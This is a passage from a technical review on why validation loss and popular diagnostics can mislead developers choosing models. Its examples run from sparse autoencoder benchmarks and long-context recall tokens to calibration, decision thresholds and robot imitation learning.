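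The most striking result was for Matryoshka autoencoders, which have nested sets of latents, such as the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Each set must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the sets' errors. In the pig example, suppose the smallest set has room for a mammal latent but not a pig latent. If the mammal latent is active for "pig", that set's squared error is 1, because only p is missing. If absorption has made it inactive, the error is 2. The extra error discourages absorption, but requiring the small sets to work alone leaves less freedom to optimise the full set.

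With fewer than 100 active latents per token, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven architectures on loss recovered. But it led on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), especially with 40 to 200 active latents. On SCR and absorption, hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka beat the others by 30–40%. A developer who chose an architecture by reconstruction would have picked BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens.

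Reconstruction could also mislead a developer about how large to make a sparse autoencoder. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. But absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared with more than 200 active latents, and on SCR it didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. The differences in sparse probing were small everywhere. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the eight measures into one score, because the measures have different scales and noise levels and any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

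### Similar reconstruction, different features

Two sparse autoencoders can have similar loss recovered and still learn different features. Developers normally train them on squared error in the activations, whereas "end-to-end" training also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) compared autoencoders trained end to end on 500 million tokens with others trained mostly on squared error, adding the prediction penalty only for the last 25 million tokens. Both kinds reached similar cross-entropy, but the end-to-end autoencoders scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR.

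It isn't clear why. Karvonen suspected that related activations within each batch might be the cause, because end-to-end training has to process text in order and can't shuffle the activations as developers normally do. Raising the batch size from 2 sequences to 32 made little difference, but that experiment covered only the short final stage of training. Karvonen also suggests that the end-to-end features may be closer to the ones the language model uses, which could be more entangled than the diagnostics assume. If so, the lower scores would not mean the autoencoders are worse.

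The amount of training data can also change the features much more than the reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token version. To compare features, they paired each latent with its best match in the 500-million-token version and counted it as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions both matched closely. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were shared with 5 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million.

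In one poorly matched pair, the latent from the small run responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting. Someone who trained only the small autoencoder could not have detected this mismatch from its reconstruction. A lack of data doesn't fully explain the low percentages. Earlier research found that only about 30% of features recurred when the same autoencoder was retrained from a different random seed, so even a second full-sized run might not match well.

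### An audit of the diagnostics

These comparisons rely on SAEBench's diagnostics, which have problems of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, proposes five requirements for a good diagnostic:

- Its score rises with the true quality of the features, in cases where researchers know the true features.
- Its score rises over the course of training.
- It gives the same autoencoder the same score when someone repeats the test with a new random seed.
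- It separates different autoencoders by much more than its normal fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next.
- It ranks autoencoders in the same order when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

Chanin applied these to sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes. The last is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

#### Repeating the test

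Chanin began by scoring the same finished autoencoder five times with different seeds, so any variation came from the test. The last column in the table shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be before a single run of each is good evidence of a difference. This gap is about 3.93 times the standard deviation, a multiple that accounts for estimating the noise from only five runs.

| Diagnostic | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
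|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP was even less reliable at its usual setting of 10 deleted latents. Its average score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the average score, for TPP to distinguish them reliably.

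#### Comparing scores with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies like mammal and pig, and tested 35 autoencoders covering five architectures and seven levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so it was expected to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Chanin measured true quality as the average similarity between each latent's direction and that of its best-matching known feature.

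Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between each diagnostic and true quality, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two agree on the order of the models. Sparse probing did well, with a correlation of 0.82 when probes used 16 latents to recognise combinations of features. But on single features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, which left little room to distinguish them, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

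TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. Strangely, its correlation rose to 0.42 when the test used rare features that the autoencoders weren't expected to have learned. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents deleted, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so at the larger settings it tended to score worse autoencoders higher. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and even with 10 latents deleted, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

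Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't test them this way. The synthetic results may also depend on how the data were built. In variants where features were more or less frequent or varied more in strength, SCR's correlation at 10 deletions ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders.

#### Following scores through training

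Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Most diagnostics improved as training continued, but TPP and SCR with 50 or more latents deleted fell in all four autoencoders. In both BatchTopK models, SCR fell even with 10 deleted.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad diagnostic, which assumes that more training produces better features. But training only optimizes the loss, and absorption can lower the loss while making a feature worse, so a falling SCR score might reflect real damage. A falling score would be weak evidence by itself, but SCR and TPP also did badly when tested against known features, where the right answer doesn't depend on that assumption. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

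#### Separating similar autoencoders

Developers more often need to compare small variations on a design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested sets each training step used, with three random seeds for each version. For each of 34 measures, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the version and how much came from the seed or the choice of checkpoint. A measure counted as reliable if the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

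Only seven of the 34 measures passed. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) all measure reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent and sae-probes with five. For nine of the 34 measures, each seed produced a different winner.

Of the quality measures, reconstruction error separated the four versions most clearly, ranking them in the same order with every seed. In the earlier comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the differences between autoencoders were about 14 times the noise for squared error, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for automated interpretability.

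The version with the fewest nested sets always had the lowest reconstruction error, but this clear signal isn't necessarily the right one. Each extra set puts another constraint on reconstruction, so the ranking is expected and would probably have been the same whether or not the extra sets improved the features. With five latents, the version with two sets did best on sae-probes for all three seeds, though agreement like that would happen by chance one time in 16.

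Even the most reliable diagnostics can miss serious damage. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions so that they no longer belonged to the right latents, the sae-probes score was still 0.881 and the automated interpretability score was still 0.790, because both depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP dropped to around zero, so they can detect gross damage even though they rank working autoencoders badly. Reconstruction error would have exposed the problem, so it is worth measuring alongside the diagnostics.

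### What remains of the Matryoshka result

Two of Matryoshka's five wins are on SCR and TPP. Without them, it still leads on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing, but the evidence for these three is uneven.

RAVEL is the best supported. It was highly repeatable and one of the few diagnostics that could separate similar autoencoders, although nobody has checked it against known features. Sparse probing tracked the true features in the synthetic test. However, Karvonen and colleagues mainly used the one-latent version, which needs a difference of about 0.035 between single runs, and their scores fell within a narrow range. The win on sparse probing is therefore probably weak evidence unless the gap is large or repeated runs confirm it.

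Absorption is harder to judge. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench's absorption measure, left it out of the audit because it tests for one specific fault rather than general quality, so we don't know how noisy it is or how well it would do against known features. But the reported differences were large, and we have a clear reason to expect them, since the nested sets directly discourage absorption. This makes the result more credible than a lead with no such explanation, though it still needs an audit.

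Matryoshka's SCR win may also have some value, because Karvonen and colleagues reported it with 20 latents deleted, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with true quality in Chanin's synthetic test. However, the score at that setting fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion training tokens for the two BatchTopK autoencoders, while it rose by 0.008 for one of the Matryoshka models. The size of Matryoshka's lead therefore depends partly on how long the autoencoders are trained.

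Matryoshka autoencoders are still a reasonable choice for someone who needs separate, complete features, but two or three diagnostics support that choice rather than five. This evidence doesn't help much in choosing between two slightly different Matryoshka designs.

### Do interpretable features make better tools?

Researchers also use autoencoders to steer language models. They add a latent's direction to the model's activations during generation, aiming to push the text towards the corresponding concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher automated-interpretability scores steer models better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures (not including Matryoshka) and six levels of sparsity. Another language model judged whether the steered text contained the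 concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30. Across all possible pairs of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents. It was slightly negative with 520 or more, but this could easily be due to chance.

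Part of the problem is that many latents have little effect on what a language model writes. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and kept the latents with the largest effects. On Gemma-2-2B, selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 out of a possible 2. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

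Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge even more among the most effective features. Their result does not support a conclusion that strong, because a percentage improvement depends on the starting score, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first has more room to improve. Correlating interpretability with the final steering scores would be a better test. For now, the initial correlation of 0.30 is more useful, and it is too low for developers to choose an autoencoder for steering by its interpretability score when they can test steering directly.

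## What an average log loss hides

For topic models and sparse autoencoders, the loss can fail to measure what developers want. Log loss does measure how well ordinary language models and classifiers predict, but it averages over many predictions. The few predictions that matter to a user can have little effect on that average, and a few that don't matter can account for most of it.

### Rare tokens that decide the task

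Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a long document determine whether a model can answer questions about it. A new model is better than the old one by 0.5 nats on those tokens and worse by 0.006 nats on the rest. Its average loss changes by

0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.99 × 0.006 = +0.00094

The new model gives the important tokens about 65% more probability, yet its loss is higher, so a developer choosing by loss would keep the old model.

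*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of dilution in models that read long texts. Developers had often taken low perplexity on a long document as evidence that a model could use all of it. The paper examined LongEval, a test in which the model must find one line in a very long list and report the number in it. Most of the expected answer repeats the question's wording, and only the number requires the list. In two models, perplexity on the number's tokens closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it.

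The important tokens aren't labeled in ordinary text, so Fang and colleagues looked for them by comparing the probability a model gives each token given all the preceding text with the probability it gives given only the most recent part. In a collection of government reports, the longer context raised the log probability by more than 2 (about a sevenfold increase in probability) for fewer than 10% of tokens.

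Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity on those tokens alone, excluding any that remain hard to predict even with the full text. They use one strong model to select the tokens, so every model is tested on roughly the same ones. The table shows how each measure correlated with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

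| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The contrast may exaggerate the harm done by averaging, because some of the models split text into different tokens, so their ordinary perplexities aren't comparable. LongPPL is also a specialised tool. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried it on short passages of step-by-step reasoning, where its rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

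*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that an error's contribution to the average loss can be arbitrarily small. Its example is a model that has to copy a string of bits exactly. The proof covers transformers, the standard design for language models, with most of the common ways of encoding position.

1. Suppose the model copies some very long string, such as all zeros, correctly and confidently.
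2. Changing one bit of a long enough input barely changes the model's output probabilities. Given a string with a single 1 in it, the model will therefore still write all zeros, which is wrong.
3. The loss on the changed bit has an upper limit, because software stops probabilities from reaching zero. Divided by the length of the string, it becomes negligible.

For instance, if the model gives the changed bit a probability of one in a million, the mistake adds 13.8 nats to the total loss. Over 10,000 bits, that raises the average by only 0.0014 nats per bit.

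### Recall in models without full attention

Transformers use attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. This takes a lot of computation in long texts, so researchers have developed designs that need less. Average loss can make these designs look closer to attention than they are.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using filters that stay the same for every text. The paper measured log loss separately on tokens that a model could recall from earlier in the text. After reading "Hakuna Matata means no worries", for example, a model should be able to complete a second "Hakuna Matata means no". A token counted as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that was rare in the training data but had already appeared in the text. These made up 6.4% of all tokens. The table gives the log loss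 of two models of about the same size.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 360 million parameters | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV, 351 million parameters | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

Loss ranks the two models correctly for anyone who needs recall. But a developer might well accept an overall difference of only 0.03 nats for a cheaper model, without knowing that the loss on recall tokens had nearly doubled. Across the gated-convolution models, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap to attention on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model 20 times its size on these tokens.

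Newer designs have narrowed the gap enough to reverse the ranking by average loss. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained 340-million-parameter models with linear attention, which compresses everything the model has read into a memory of fixed size. The best of these designs was Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Its loss on recall tokens was 0.12 nats higher than that of full attention, and 0.33 nats higher when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. But recall tokens were only 1.7% of the text, and KDA's loss was 0.02 nats lower on the rest. Its average loss therefore works out to about 0.018 nats lower, so a developer choosing by loss would pick the model with worse recall.

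A task test can miss this difference too. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited documents to contain a different answer to a trivia question, and measured how often each model gave the new answer. With the original question as the prompt, full attention scored 16.4% and KDA 14.4%. When the prompt was the four words just before the answer in the document, full attention scored 73.8% and KDA 60.3%.

Dilution also affects what models learn. DeltaNet, another linear-attention design, predicted 56% of the tokens correctly when repeating a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95.4% for full attention. It could predict about half the tokens of such text without seeing the passage. After training specifically on copying, it reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, so its memory was large enough. Standard training had done little to teach the model to use that memory for copying, because ordinary text contains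 so few recall tokens.

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore changed the last fifth of training. They repeated some sentences within each text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a longer context. Averaged over four linear-attention designs, accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 at question answering. Average perplexity on two standard language-modelling tests also rose by 2.0, so a developer who kept only changes that lowered perplexity would have rejected this one.

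Average loss can also hide differences between hybrid models, which combine full attention with a method that needs less computation. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that validation loss was almost the same for full attention and six hybrids, while LongPPL differed widely when training was short. They then removed the position information from the full-attention layers of one hybrid. The table shows how this changed its scores on tests that require finding a fact hidden in a long text, and its average score on 19 tasks with short texts.

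| Model size | Hidden-fact score, before and after | Short-task average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 billion parameters | 49.6 → 67.8 | 38.0 → 37.9 |
| 0.66 billion parameters | 65.9 → 82.3 | 41.3 → 41.3 |

Validation loss hardly changed. Qiao and colleagues measured it on ordinary web text, which probably contains few tokens that depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. Singling out those tokens would therefore help only if the test also used longer documents. The LongPPL gaps between the hybrids shrank with more training, so a design that looks poor after a short run may just be slower to learn.

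The choice of average matters for speech as well as text. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced perplexity over all tokens with measures that agreed better with human ratings and changed how the models compared.

### Groups of people hidden in the average

The diluted examples may all come from one group of people. Suppose a model's loss is 0.30 for everyone, and a new version doubles it to 0.60 for a group that makes up 2% of the test data. This adds 0.006 to the average, and a drop of about 2% in everyone else's loss cancels it.

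Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification, because the groups that matter often have no label in the data. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs, for example, may learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Performance on clinically important groups can differ by more than 20% in relative terms. However, at least one network for collapsed lungs has done about as well in every subgroup tested as it did overall.

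Larger models close some of these gaps and widen others. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 255 language models trained on three text collections, with computing budgets that differed by up to a factor of 100. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gaps between subjects mostly closed. For models trained on one of the collections, loss was 29% higher on the humanities than on science and technology at the smallest budget, and within 5% at the largest.

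They also measured bits per byte on written English from different countries. It fell with scale for every variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada, but grew by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lanka. In one collection, the gaps for Nigeria and Singapore were within a percentage point of each other at the smallest budget, but about 5% and 2% at the largest. An average over all the varieties would have fallen smoothly.

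A growing relative gap doesn't prove that models learn Nigerian English more slowly. Some text is harder to predict however good the model is, and this fixed difference becomes a larger share of the loss as the avoidable part shrinks. The formula Held and colleagues fitted has no term for this difference. Still, they found a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 between the rate of improvement on a variety of English and the number of English speakers online in its country, so a shortage of training text is a likely cause of the growing gap. It is unclear how much a gap of a few per cent in bits per byte affects users.

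### A few confident mistakes

A few predictions can also have too much influence on the average. The loss on an example, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so one very confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good predictions. The table compares two classifiers that decide whether each of 100 scans shows a disease.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95, with probability 0.9 | 98, with probability 0.99 |
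| Wrong answers | 5, giving the truth 0.3 | 2, giving the truth 0.000001 |
| Total loss on correct answers | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Total loss on wrong answers | 6.0 | 27.6 |
| Average loss | 0.16 | 0.29 |

B makes fewer than half as many mistakes as A, but its loss is nearly twice as high. Two scans account for about 97% of B's loss. Limiting B's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 changes none of its answers but lowers its loss to 0.10, well below A's.

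Whether the penalty on B is appropriate depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the hospital needs only a yes or no for each scan, B is better. But suppose the hospital sends any answer with a probability below 0.8 to a radiologist. A gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.7, so the radiologist would see all five. B's two mistakes are its most confident answers, and the radiologist would see neither.

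Log loss is sensitive to calibration as well as accuracy. A model is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Veličković and colleagues separate the two with a simple model of a yes-or-no classifier that always gives its chosen answer the same probability q and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is

L = −a × log q − (1 − a) × log(1 − q)

A classifier that is right 80% of the time but gives each answer a probability of only 0.6 has a log loss of 0.592. The table shows how accurate a more confident classifier must be to match that loss.

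| Probability it gives its answers | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.592 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80.0% |
| 0.8 | 73.4% |
| 0.95 | 81.6% |
| 0.99 | 87.3% |
| 0.999 | 91.4% |

Loss can therefore favour the less accurate classifier. A classifier that is right 75% of the time has a lower loss than the original if its confidence is 0.8, while one that is right 87% of the time has a higher loss than the original if its confidence is 0.99.

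In this simple model, calibration removes the problem. For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when q equals a, and that minimum falls as accuracy rises above 50%, so if both classifiers are calibrated, the more accurate one always has the lower loss. Real classifiers vary their confidence from example to example, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly. But recalibrating each candidate on held-out data before comparing losses takes little compute and should remove much of the distortion.

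A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may not stay so when the data change. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. The experiment used one small model and a task where getting transformers to handle longer inputs is notoriously hard, so it doesn't show how often the reversal happens elsewhere. But it gives developers a reason to distrust log loss when they test a model on data unlike its training data.

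### Only the gap between answers counts

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option more probability than any other. Log loss depends only on the right option's probability, so accuracy and log loss can move in opposite directions.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Their paper, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, is mainly about diffusion models, but this was an ordinary model that predicts the next token. After a while its validation loss began to rise, the usual sign that a model is memorising its training data. Its loss on the correct options of multiple-choice questions rose too, but its loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening.

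Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 on the right option and 2.5 on the only wrong one, and these losses later rise to 3.0 and 4.0. The right option has become less probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability has risen from 62% to 73%.

Ni and colleagues found that benchmark scores often kept improving after validation loss began to rise. A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have missed those gains. Scores did eventually fall when the training data was repeated enough times, so the rising loss did predict a decline, but early. Using accuracy to decide when to stop has its own risk, because a measure that changes in steps can lead developers to end a run too soon.

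Ni and colleagues also trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Better text improved benchmark scores, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss. They attribute this mismatch to overconfidence. But the validation text came from a different collection than the training text, so it may simply have resembled the medium-quality text most closely.

Loss on the correct answer can also improve while the model's choice gets worse. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04, while a wrong option's rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Loss on the right option falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the model now chooses the wrong one. Bits per byte on correct answers has this weakness, though it otherwise works well for comparing small models.

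Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the wrong answer options matter. Using five families of language models, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's score on each benchmark question and the compute used to train it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they divided that probability by the total given to all the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

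This happens because probability on the wrong options also changes as models grow, and less predictably. These correlations measure how well compute predicts a score, not whether loss picks the better of two models. But they show that loss on the right answers can improve smoothly while accuracy changes erratically.

Changing the question format can help. In the usual format, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Held and colleagues kept the list but scored each option by the probability of its letter and full text together. The amount of compute then explained 61% of the variation in loss, up from 28%, while the best accuracy barely changed (81.3% against 82.0%). Loss in this format also predicted the accuracy of models from other developers. A suitable format may therefore often make the gap between loss and multiple-choice accuracy manageable.

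### Every decision threshold at once

Even a classifier with sensible probabilities may suit one user and not another, because the same error can be worse for one of them. Suppose a doctor uses the scan classifiers to decide whom to treat, and the harms are scaled so that treating a healthy patient does harm c and missing a sick one does harm 1 − c. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × c from treating and p × (1 − c) from not treating. Treating does less expected harm when p is greater than c, so the threshold depends on how the two harms compare. A doctor who considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm should treat anyone with a probability above 0.2.

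Log loss is the integral of these losses over every threshold c from 0 to 1, weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)).

- A sick patient goes untreated at every threshold above p. The weighted cost is the integral of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)), which is 1/c, from p to 1. That equals −log p.
- A healthy patient gets treated at every threshold below p. The weighted cost is the integral of c/(c(1 − c)), which is 1/(1 − c), from 0 to p. That equals −log(1 − p).

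These are the log losses for the two kinds of patient. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that other proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events, besides log loss, are also averages over thresholds, with different weights.

The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, but about 101 at 0.01 and 1,001 at 0.001. This explains why classifier B did so badly. If its two mistakes are missed cases, each has a loss of 13.8 nats, and 9.2 of those come from thresholds below 0.01. A doctor would use such a threshold only if they thought a missed case was more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

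The table compares the classifiers at particular thresholds, assuming that 50 of the 100 patients are sick and every mistake in the earlier table is a missed case.

| Threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 2.24 | A |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.9 | B |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.1 | B |

A gives its five difficult patients a probability of 0.3 and the healthy ones 0.1, so it makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.2 but misses those five at 0.5. Although A has a lower average log loss than B, a doctor who uses a threshold of 0.5 should choose B.

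A developer who knows the costs can compare the classifiers at the right threshold. One who knows them only roughly can add up the costs over a plausible range of thresholds, using the same weights. The total is 4.2 for A and 1.7 for B between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero for A and 2.2 for B between 0.1 and 0.3.

Log loss is the right criterion when people use the probabilities themselves. In data compression, for example, the base-2 log loss is the number of bits an ideal program needs to store the text, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Log loss also suits a forecast that other software combines with further evidence, where a probability of one in a million has very different consequences from one in a hundred.

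Log loss is also a reasonable default when a developer doesn't know the costs or when users have many different ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is another proper scoring rule, and it gives every threshold the same weight. It is 0.034 for A and 0.020 for B, so it ranks B first. Log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds, which makes sense if a rare, very confident mistake could do serious harm.

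## When a model's outputs feed back into its inputs

Developers usually compute validation loss on recorded data. At each step the model predicts what comes next from what really happened before, so its earlier mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In use, many models have to continue from the results of their own predictions. A robot's last movement affects what its camera records next, and a molecular simulation moves its atoms according to forces that a model has just predicted. An early mistake can lead to situations that the recordings don't contain, where validation loss is a poor guide to how well the model will do.

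### How small errors compound

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The harm from a mistake depends on whether the model recovers. Suppose a model on course has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of 1 step off course if it always recovers after one step, and about 37 if it never recovers. Without recovery, the number of steps off course also grows much faster than the length of the task, since it averages only about 0.5 over 10 steps. A model that is half as likely to make a mistake but never recovers spends about 22 of 100 steps off course, so it does far worse than the model that recovers, even though it has the lower error rate on recorded data.

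Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a worst-case limit for models that learn to copy an expert's actions. If a task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and the model disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of them, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The worst case occurs when all the mistakes fall on the first step. The model then goes wrong there with probability Tε, and that mistake can lead to a penalty of up to 1 on each of the T steps.

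The bound holds only if the number of steps is fixed, each step's cost is between 0 and 1, and ε is the true error rate in the situations the expert encounters, which a validation set can only estimate. It does not depend on the model being able to recover from mistakes, so it can be very pessimistic. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the limit is 100, which is already the highest possible cost. If the model always recovers within a few steps, the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to T.

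When a model's future observations depend on its earlier actions, they violate the usual assumption in statistical learning that examples are independent and come from a single distribution (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). One remedy is to train over several rounds in which the model acts for itself, so that it also learns from the situations its actions lead to.

### Robots that never start moving

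Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how well validation loss picks checkpoints. They trained controllers on 200 human demonstrations of each simulated task, holding out 30% for validation. The tasks included Square, in which a robot fits a square nut over a rod, and Transport, in which two robot arms pass a hammer between them. They tested each checkpoint 50 times and averaged the results over three training runs.

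| Task | Success of the best checkpoint | Success of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Transport | 64.0% | 0.7% |

Validation loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards. Picking the best of about 40 checkpoints favours lucky ones, though with 50 trials each, luck probably adds only about ten percentage points to the chosen checkpoint's measured success rate. Some of the rise in loss may have been harmless overconfidence. The controllers predicted a probability distribution over movements, but Mandlekar and colleagues ignored its learned width when they ran the robot. A distribution that was too narrow could therefore raise the loss without changing how the arm moved.

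The gap persists in newer controllers. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of controller on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran 930 trials on a real, low-cost arm, which had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling compared the controllers by action error, or how far their movements differed from the demonstrator's on held-out recordings. With 200 demonstrations, action error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90, so controllers with lower error tended to succeed less often. A version of Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

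In 96% of this version's trials, the arm never left its starting position, so a build-up of small errors wasn't the main cause of failure. The demonstrations began with a pause, so the correct prediction for the opening frames was to hold still. The demonstrator soon moved, which changed the view. But when the robot's arm holds still, the view barely changes, and the model probably keeps making the same prediction. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while the validation results got slightly worse.

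The ranking is reversed partly because Cowling scored some controllers on movements much further ahead than others. SmolVLA and π0.5 are directly comparable. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In trials where the arm moved, SmolVLA's success rate was 71%, almost the same as π0.5's. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, the correlation between action error and success in those trials was −0.81.

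These results come from one task and one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations. The same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started moving in 2 of 50 trials in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

The validation loss itself was even less useful than action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while action error stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through. Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the robot, so it isn't certain that success improved along with action error. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) tested robots on inserting connectors and also found almost no correlation (0.08) between the best validation loss and success.

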